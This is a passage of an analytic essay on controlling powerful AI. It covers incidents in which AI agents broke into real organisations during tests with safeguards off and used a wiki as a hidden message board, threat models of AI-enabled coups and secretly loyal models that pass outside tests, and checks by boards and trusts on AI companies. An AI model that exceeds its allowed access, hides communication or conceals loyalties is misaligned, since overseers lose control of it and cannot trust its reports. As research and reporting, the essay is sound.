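A company with billions of runs to search might find it hard to avoid the first delay, in noticing what had happened. The second delay, in reporting it, is much harder to excuse. OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The news took several more days to reach the prime minister's office. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical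 briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable.

Another case became public through independent researchers, who documented the activity of OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a little-used German-language programming site. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site, starting in mid-May. Fortune (2026) reported that they had used it as a private message board for about two months. According to Reuters, OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Fortune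 also reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress.

Late disclosure matters even when the damage is small. For almost three months, Australian officials didn't know about a weakness in their portal, so they couldn't repair it, and anyone else could have found it. Their security agencies had missed the intrusion, so they depended on a report from the company whose agent had caused it.

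### Testing with the safeguards off

The agents in both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents lacked protections that OpenAI gives its public models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, described this as a wider practice at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. One of them, Alan Chan, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, without naming one.

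Chan and his colleague Sam Manning work outside the AI companies, but they had just published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. Both companies have confirmed part of what they said. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off in the Hugging Face test, and Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models had run without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three organisations.

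Anthropic had disclosed those three cases itself. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice it. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the company attributed the cases to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that left internet access available.

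Two organisations shared responsibility for a test, and a connection that should have been closed stayed open. The failure resembles the technician's forgotten cable, but on a larger scale. It also resembles the failure before the Fort Hood shooting, when FBI-led teams in two cities each thought the other was reading Nidal Hasan's emails.

Government testers had similar trouble. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 attempts by models to compromise real people and organisations during its own hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made two. Poor judgement at one company probably doesn't fully explain these failures, because people at several organisations had set up tests that didn't allow for everything the models could do.

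Companies have a fair reason to remove a model's safeguards for testing. If a model refuses to attempt a hacking problem, testers learn little about whether it could solve one, and a company that underestimates a model may release something dangerous. But removing safeguards leaves the model least restrained when people know least about it, so somebody should watch it more closely than usual. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was using its best monitoring elsewhere.

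### People who used their access

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. The company promised checks to stop employees from changing those instructions without review.

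A review requirement is a simple form of multi-party approval, and one person apparently avoided it. This was the second such episode in three months. In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for making that change without asking.

Outsiders have only xAI's word about who was responsible in May. Musk, who controls the company, had himself promoted similar claims about South Africa, so people wondered whether the change had come from higher up. No public evidence shows that it did. The two explanations would call for different remedies, because stricter review can stop an employee who acts alone but does little to stop an owner who can tell the reviewers what to approve.

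In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while building ties with technology companies in China. Google did not discover this until late 2023. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while Ding was in China. The colleague may have seen this as a small favour, as the prison guard Gene Palmer did when he carried the frozen meat.

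Ding took designs for the systems that train and run AI, but not an AI model. The case shows that a trusted employee at a rich and technically skilled company could take secrets for a year without being caught. It doesn't show how well Google or anyone else guards a finished model, which companies may protect more closely.

Outsiders can also gain access through business partners. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of them had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too risky for general release and had offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems.

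None of these cases involves a director quietly using a confined model against rivals or the public, but that is weak reassurance. Users noticed xAI's change to Grok because Grok gave bizarre answers in public, and Ding left files that investigators could trace. A director who asked an internal model for business strategy would leave no comparable evidence for outsiders to find, and might not be breaking any company rule.

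### Employees who doubt their own company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November 2026, draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

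Researchers and employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profits before safety. Employees at more than one company thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company was responsible for how it trained and used its models as well as for releasing them. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had already delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

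Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small part of the staff at two large companies. Worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The article can't show what share of employees agree, and the sources disagreed about what to do. Their fears about executives are predictions about future choices. Even so, the sources have first-hand knowledge, and their financial interest in their employers' success gives them a reason to stay quiet.

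One idea under discussion was to use future frontier models only inside the companies. This would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and most were copies of a model the company never meant to release. Internal use would also mean that only the executives these employees distrust could direct the most capable systems.

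### What incident reports can show

After July 2026, nobody can reasonably maintain that a leading AI company would always notice when its models got out, or that staff who saw a warning would always stop the test. One well-documented incident is enough to refute such claims, just as one lost AI-box game was.

Published reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because companies largely choose which ones to disclose. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain* that federal regulation is light and the companies decide when to report worrying behaviour by their AI. This habit is older than the recent incidents. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. According to a New York Times report summarised by Newser, executives told staff and the board but not the public or federal law enforcement. Their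 stated reason was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

Selective disclosure can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose one company has 40 incidents in a year, notices 20 and publishes five, while another has 20, notices 18 and publishes all 18. The second company has half as many incidents but more than three times as many on the public record. Anthropic searched its old tests and published what it found, and it would be unreasonable to judge it more harshly for that than for staying silent.

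Most reports also omit the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Anthropic's disclosure is a rare exception. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six of them, about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents.

The figure is useful but easy to misread. Many of those runs may have had no path to the outside world, and such runs can't show what a model does when it finds one. If, purely for illustration, the connection had been open in 600 runs, the rate among those would be 1%. Neither rate measures how reliable the staff were. That would require knowing how many tests people set up, how many they set up wrongly, and how many of their mistakes somebody caught in time.

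Separating human faults from technical ones is also difficult, and the choice of label can suit whoever writes the report. The Hugging Face break-in depended both on software flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about and on decisions to leave safeguards off, run impossible tasks for days and carry on after an alert. Emphasizing the software flaws makes the break-in sound like bad luck and spares the staff who made those decisions. Blaming a single employee, as xAI's explanation seemed to, spares the managers who gave that employee so much access.

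Outside investigators can help if they are allowed to ask about the staff. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and say its researchers were forthcoming. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed scope excluded how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators reported no important removals beyond those they noted. They had so much material that they relied heavily on an AI model to read it, and that model was one of the two involved in the attack. They didn't notice the model lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

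Their findings therefore concern the agents. Nearly everything public about what OpenAI's staff saw, thought and decided between May and July comes from OpenAI. The company has been candid about several embarrassing facts, including the June alert. It has not said publicly which managers knew what, or whether anyone argued for stopping the tests and was overruled.

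## Whether any group can be trusted with a powerful AI it controls

Suppose nobody releases a laboratory's boxed AI, it finds no way out, and it answers every question truthfully. Its owners can then do whatever the answers make possible, even if the AI has no plans of its own. In their 2012 paper on oracle AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the first group with a superintelligent oracle would have "immense power".

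### What an owner could do with yes and no

Limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers makes it hard for the AI to persuade people but restrains its owner much less. Suppose a laboratory's director asks the AI every working day whether a certain price will rise, and bets a tenth of a private fund's current value on the answer at even odds. If the AI is right on 150 days out of 250, the fund ends the year at 1.1^150 × 0.9^100, or about 43 times its original size. Over that year the AI sends out 250 bits, roughly the information in 31 typed characters.

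Real markets would move against a trader who grew that fast. But the director could ask other questions, such as whether a certain minister would give in to a threat, or whether a rival's software has a flaw worth looking for.

### Two agency problems, and the people they leave out

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats control of an AI project as a pair of principal-agent problems. Such a problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. In a summary of the book for IEET, the philosopher John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer can't tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent won't have to live in the chosen house.

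The sponsors of an AI project, who may be rich investors or a government, need its developers to carry out the sponsors' wishes, and the developers need the AI to carry out their own. Bostrom considers the sponsors' problem fairly ordinary and focuses mostly on the developers' problem, which he calls the control problem.

The distinction helps classify the ways a box can fail. A developer who sells a copy of the AI has cheated the sponsors, while an AI that escapes has defeated the developers. But in both cases, success means doing what the sponsors want. If the sponsors want to rig an election, loyal developers and an obedient AI will help them do it, because the voters are not principals in either relationship.

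The voters might be better off if the sponsors' agents were less reliable. A developer who refuses an order, or tells a newspaper about it, is an agency problem for the sponsors but a safeguard for everyone else. Danaher mentions that companies often pay managers in shares so that their interests match the owners'. Employees who own shares in an AI company have a similar reason to want the company to dominate, and less reason to object to how it does so.

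### Programmers as "ordinary shmucks"

There is a different worry about well-meaning developers. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a team that had solved the technical problems and could make a superintelligence pursue any goal the team chose. The team would then be choosing for all of humanity. Its programmers, he wrote, are "ordinary shmucks" who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

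Yudkowsky worried less that the people controlling an AI would be wicked than that they would be wrong and leave no way to correct the error. People kept proposing short lists of moral principles to build into an AI without asking what would happen if the list was mistaken. Moral views change quickly. He pointed out that one need not be very old to remember racially segregated buses, and that later generations may be horrified by something that seems normal now.

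Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and act where those wishes agree. If those wishes were too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail safely. He also imagined an objector called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky replied that even a completely selfish person should want the programmers to ignore such claims, because that person has no way to replace Dennis's name with their own.

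Yudkowsky acknowledged that the proposal doesn't entirely remove the programmers' privilege. They still have to define what counts as somebody's wish, and the starting point could greatly affect where the process ends. Nobody knows how to build such a system.

The owners of a boxed oracle gradually settle humanity's goals by deciding what to ask it and which answers to act on. The oracle might still seem more modest, because nobody has to settle those goals before switching it on.

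### Replacing the people who could refuse

The most detailed account of how owners might misuse an AI is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. The most likely culprits are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The argument concerns systems well beyond those of April 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and a company could run millions of copies of them.

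Even dictators need help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials process arrests and workers keep the power on. Suppose a plan needs 20 people, each with a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is only about 12%. If AI systems replace 17 of them, the chance that the other three cooperate is about 73%.

Refusing orders has sometimes changed the outcome of events. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the Chinese army replaced him and other officers carried out the order. The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, which is a simplification, because people watch what their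 colleagues do and one refusal can lead to others.

AI replacements would change this because copies of one model will mostly make the same choice, and whoever trains the model largely determines it in advance. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since people would press for them to obey the law, but it describes how they could become so. In one scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers say these would harm productivity. In another, a country under threat rushes to deploy robot soldiers that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.

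The same uniformity could in principle make AI a better safeguard than people are. A model that had learned to refuse illegal orders might refuse them when frightened conscripts would obey. However, plotters may be able to stay within the law for a long time, and strict obedience to the law has drawbacks. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that automating an army means deciding beforehand which side it would take in a constitutional crisis, and that people should think hard before automating one.

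### Loyalties that nobody can see

An AI workforce openly loyal to a plotter would attract attention, so the plotter has a reason to hide the loyalty. Researchers have already trained models that behave well until some condition is met and then pursue a different goal. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to train a leading company's main model this way without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk.

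That protection weakens as AI takes over AI research. A chief executive could replace human researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model could then pass the loyalty on to the successor it helps build. After a few generations, the company's models might help design military systems that carry the same loyalty. Even thorough testing by the army might miss the tampering, which would have happened years earlier inside a private company. The company's auditors may also have weaker AI than the company does, or too little access to its training data.

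Filan objected that a chief executive who succeeds in building an AI with a hidden loyalty has also learned that such an AI can hide its loyalties. The AI might be fooling the chief executive too, and secretly serving itself. Filan argued that even a one-in-twenty chance of this should deter someone who already has a comfortable life.

Davidson disagreed, arguing that the company could teach the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests of its own that the AI had never seen. He added that a company that has already decided to release its AI widely has accepted some risk that the AI is serving itself. But he conceded that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster than other companies spread theirs, so a leader who took that risk seriously might hold back. His reply is therefore strongest for reckless leaders, who are also the ones people should worry about most.

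### Access that nobody else has

A secretly loyal army is possible only if the army has adopted AI. Exclusive access to powerful AI requires much less, and it most closely resembles a boxed oracle with one authorised user. Forethought expects access to the best AI to become concentrated in fewer projects, because costs are rising, an AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a large one, and governments may merge projects for security.

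It also predicts that access will narrow inside each project. Companies already keep their newest models from the public for months. As models become more dangerous, companies may also restrict their own employees, and AI may replace many of those employees. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. Each restriction on other people would be a sensible precaution, but together the restrictions would leave a handful of people with the most powerful AI.

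These leaders could then use it to plan a takeover, break into other people's systems or design weapons in secret. They might not need many weapons. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. A plotter therefore succeeds by making everyone believe that everyone else has already given in, traditionally by capturing the radio station. Davidson reasons that a secretly loyal tenth of an automated army might be enough if the rest did nothing in a confusing crisis. Forethought adds that an AI adviser consulted by most officers could serve the same purpose as the radio station, by telling all of them at once that the coup has broad support.

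Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access also reinforce each other. For instance, openly loyal AI researchers could install secret loyalties, and a leader with exclusive access to the best AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal systems adopted.

### "10%, but it's very made up"

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, "but it's very made up", and he gave no time frame. His estimate for a takeover by AI itself was about the same.

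Davidson explained roughly how he reached the number. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligence, that either their chief executives or the government would have a great deal of control over it, and that the chief executives would want more influence. As an example, he said Elon Musk was already altering Grok's instructions to promote views Musk liked, though no public evidence links Musk to the change behind the South Africa episode of May 2025. Davidson was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as installing a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, or that it would work if one did. He suggested a probability of about 40% for each.

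Multiplying the probabilities of the two uncertain steps gives 16%. That falls to 10% if the conditions Davidson called fairly likely have a combined probability of a little over 60%, which is a reasonable reading of what he said. But if the two uncertain steps were 20% each, the result would be 2.5%. While answering, Davidson also noticed that a company and a head of state are separate routes and that perhaps he should add their probabilities. Two independent routes at 10% each would give 19%. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows which assumptions someone would have to dispute to reject it.

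Davidson himself gave good reasons to doubt that the company route would work. Armed forces will have hundreds of specialised systems, not just a chatbot connected to their drones, and the company's AI would have to help build them so that they all secretly obeyed the same master. Contractors would review the designs, and the armed forces already look for Chinese spies in their supply chains. Davidson said the task might be impossible.

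### What the founders told each other

People who run AI companies have had similar worries about each other. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise much more money. Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted initial control of it. In September, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Sam Altman, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

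Musk had said he didn't want to control the final system. Sutskever answered that the negotiations had shown how important absolute control was to Musk. The founders had feared that Demis Hassabis, who led the rival DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever thought it was a bad idea to respond by letting Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk broke off the talks and left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The emails became public in 2024 through his lawsuit against the company.

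The founders had chosen each other, shared a mission and were particularly worried about one person controlling AI, yet their emails show that they still couldn't agree on which of them was safe to put in charge. But people bargaining over shares and titles have reasons to make each other's demands sound sinister, and the emails can't show what Musk or Altman would have done with an AGI.

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to seize power, after several kinds of government. He admitted that this was awkward for someone in his position to say. The companies control the data centres, know best how to use the models and have daily contact with huge numbers of people, whose opinions they could try to influence. He thought their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny. His admission is more persuasive than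 the same claim from a competitor, but it is easy for a chief executive to make and does not commit any company to anything.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Within weeks of that essay, Anthropic and the US government were fighting over who decides how a powerful AI is used. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline taken from a later court opinion. In January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such language. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude posed a significant supply chain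 risk. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful punishment for Anthropic's views. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic afterwards, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and took seriously his warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

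Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted from its past decisions that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

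Both sides have kept their positions. Anthropic has not dropped the two prohibitions, and the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted even after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, notes that the ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, and that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

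The case tests one of the protections Forethought recommended ten months before Anthropic's refusal. Forethought wanted AI companies to write limits into their government contracts, partly because a government can't change such terms by itself. Hegseth couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but he could punish the company and find another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of the refusal. A supplier's limits can make a government explain itself in public and in court, but they can't do much more while other suppliers are available.

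It isn't obvious that AI companies should be free to limit how governments use their models. Most people would probably prefer that their government not conduct mass surveillance of them, and may be grateful that Anthropic refused to allow it. Yet nobody elected Anthropic, and another company could use the same freedom to impose limits that served its own interests. Allowing "any lawful use" instead gives the final decision to elected lawmakers, but it also permits everything they haven't yet thought to forbid, as in Forethought's story of the AI engineer that follows every legal instruction.

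### Few holders or many

If no group is clearly safe, it matters how many have such an AI. When only one does, there are fewer employees to bribe, fewer networks to break into and fewer people who might release it by mistake, but nobody can stop that group. Spreading the AI among many groups increases those security risks but means that other groups could stop any one of them.

An example with invented numbers shows why there is no generally correct answer. Suppose each group that holds the AI independently has a 2% chance per year of losing control of it, through theft or escape, and a 10% chance of being willing to misuse it badly.

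| Groups with the AI | At least one loses control of it in a year | At least one is willing to misuse it | All are willing to misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |

If decent groups can stop a bad one, the last column matters most and more holders are better. This may apply to a political takeover, which rivals could expose or resist. If one bad group can do irreversible harm by itself, for instance by making a new disease, the middle columns matter most and fewer holders are better. A powerful AI would probably make both kinds of harm possible. The figures in the last column are also too optimistic, because real AI companies share investors, suppliers and a government, any of which could push several companies in the same direction.

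A laboratory can ease the dilemma by letting more people use an AI without giving them copies of it. Forethought suggests sharing general reasoning and strategic advice widely, with the public if possible and otherwise with many employees, auditors and branches of government. It would restrict access to hacking and weapons design capabilities much more tightly, but have several people watch their use. But whoever holds the AI can cut off the other users. An AI with a secret loyalty could also give its master its best work and everyone else slightly worse advice.

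Davidson told AXRP that having two separate companies would provide much of the protection. Each company's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's system control a robot while the other's could shut it down. Even if both systems had secret loyalties, they might be loyal to different people. Like a two-person rule, this works only if the two fail independently, so the companies would have to train their systems without copying each other's methods and data.

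Some people would prefer a single government project, like the Manhattan Project. It would need only one set of guards, but it would give one group control of the AI. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed single project could be safer than present arrangements, because companies now face so few checks, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer still. Rose Hadshar, his co-author, is more sceptical. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she favoured an international body that would hire several competing developers. The body would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries shared communications satellites.

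### What might hold such a group back

Rivals are the most obvious limit on a group that controls a powerful AI. In late 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, so no director has sole access to good advice, and a company that suddenly started winning every contract and election would make the others suspicious. Forethought accepts that one dominant project would be much more dangerous than several, but doesn't think several would be safe. The number of projects could shrink, and a lead of a few months could mean a large difference in ability. If some useful measure of AI ability doubles every three months, a company six months ahead is four times as capable by that measure, and if it doubles every month, the company is 64 times as capable. Rivals also have to know that something is wrong, and a company could hide its best model.

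Governments have police, courts and armies, and Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic shows how quickly a government can damage a large AI company. This power makes a coup by a company's chief executive less likely, but it also means that a government could take over the company's AI or demand it without restrictions. A head of state could also plot a coup. Davidson considers established democracies quite resistant to military coups but less so to leaders who gradually remove the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. He thinks the danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, where leaders have already removed most of those checks.

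Slow adoption could be a stronger limit. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that organisations take decades to absorb a powerful technology, because people have to change how they work and learn which uses are safe. An oracle could design a perfect factory in an afternoon, but people would still have to obtain the land, pour the concrete and train the staff. Slow adoption also gives people time to notice problems, as when an army takes thirty years to adopt robots.

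Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt the fastest scenarios. It counts most against plots that need loyal AI throughout an army or a civil service, and much less against a leader who uses AI privately for strategy or hacking. Wars and other emergencies can make institutions adopt technology quickly. Slow adoption may also weaken oversight if courts, newspapers and legislatures take twenty years to start using AI well while the company that makes it takes one.

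The objection Hadshar takes most seriously is that almost everyone would lose if a few people held all the power. The losers would include most politicians, most billionaires and the staff of every AI company except the winner, so they all have reasons to prevent it. She told Qureshi that they might still fail. Events could move faster than institutions can respond, or a war or mass unemployment could distract everyone. People might not be able to tell a permanent shift of power from ordinary corruption, and some of those with the means to resist might be getting too rich from AI to want to.

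A few people could take control of a country without a coup. Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, in which AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose candidates. Nobody has a job, and voters pick whoever promises the best payments from the state. A small group of owners decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear about both. She says she would not be very worried about anything this extreme if AI stayed at its late 2025 level. Her fear depends on AI eventually doing nearly all human work, because people could then no longer put pressure on the powerful by refusing to work.

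## Boards, laws and other checks on the people in control

Rivals and slow adoption restrain the owners of a powerful AI more or less by accident. Deliberate checks include boards, company rules, laws and refusals trained into the AI. The value of such a check depends on whom it binds, who can overrule it, and whether it has held when tested.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal power over its chief executive than most boards do. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and they owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission instead of to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Safety was apparently part of the reason, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then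 threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

Nobody had formal authority to overrule those directors, but in practice the employees could, because the company was worth little without them. Some were loyal to Altman, and many distrusted a board that had barely explained itself. They also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

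The board may also have been wrong. Fried and Reiter argue that such directors can do too much, although people usually worry that they will do too little. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and it may have made OpenAI less safe, because some of the researchers most concerned with safety later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter compare the case with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever responded by giving the licensee the right to sell there permanently.

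According to Fried and Reiter, these are the only two firms that have ever had guardians so fully insulated from investors. Both had bad outcomes, but the directors of Ben & Jerry's had settled their disputes with Unilever in private for about twenty years before that. Scholars have little evidence of the cases in which a guardian gets its way privately.

OpenAI reorganised in 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can veto major transactions. Its safety committee can block the company's actions on safety or security grounds, and the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on those subjects. However, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so any objection from the committee would mostly go to people who had already had a chance to stop the action.

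State officials provide a more independent check. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms on which OpenAI could reorganise, and the company can ask to change those terms but can't do so alone. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI sought changes to the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing. There is no publicly known case of the safety committee blocking something that OpenAI's executives wanted to do.

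### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees?

Anthropic gave a similar job to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic divides votes among five kinds of share, according to the filing.

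| Who holds the shares | What they can vote on |
|---|---|
| The Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

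The Trust's majority on the board gives it only indirect influence over the company. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, who supervise executives, who run the company. If an executive began using an internal model for private ends, the trustees would probably find out only if a director or an employee told them.

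The Trust's majority on the board can also lapse. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the company went public. One of the Trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat, but until they did, the chief executive, whom the board supervises, had the right to break a tie.

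More importantly, other people can remove the Trust. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter reported that a large enough majority of stockholders could terminate it and dismiss the directors it had chosen. They call this a "kill switch" and approve of it because they expect it to deter trustees from the kind of overreach they see at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. Someone worried about the company's leaders would see it less favourably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. That would give them a formal procedure, whereas the OpenAI staff who supported their chief executive in 2023 beat the board by threatening to leave.

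The seven founders cast their 50.1% of the vote as a group, and a majority of them decides how, so any four who agree can settle most shareholder votes and three of the board seats. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority agrees, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The arrangement ends once it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and keep the same say.

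This is better than control by one person, which OpenAI's founders feared from each other in 2017. But the seven are hardly independent of one another. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes a close-knit group that left OpenAI together. Some of them met more than a decade ago, and two are brother and sister. Their protection from shareholders lets them give up profit for safety, but it would protect them just as well if they used the company's AI badly.

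Nobody outside Anthropic can fully assess the Trust, because the agreement that governs it is not public. No known dispute has tested it either.

### Pauses and reviews at OpenAI

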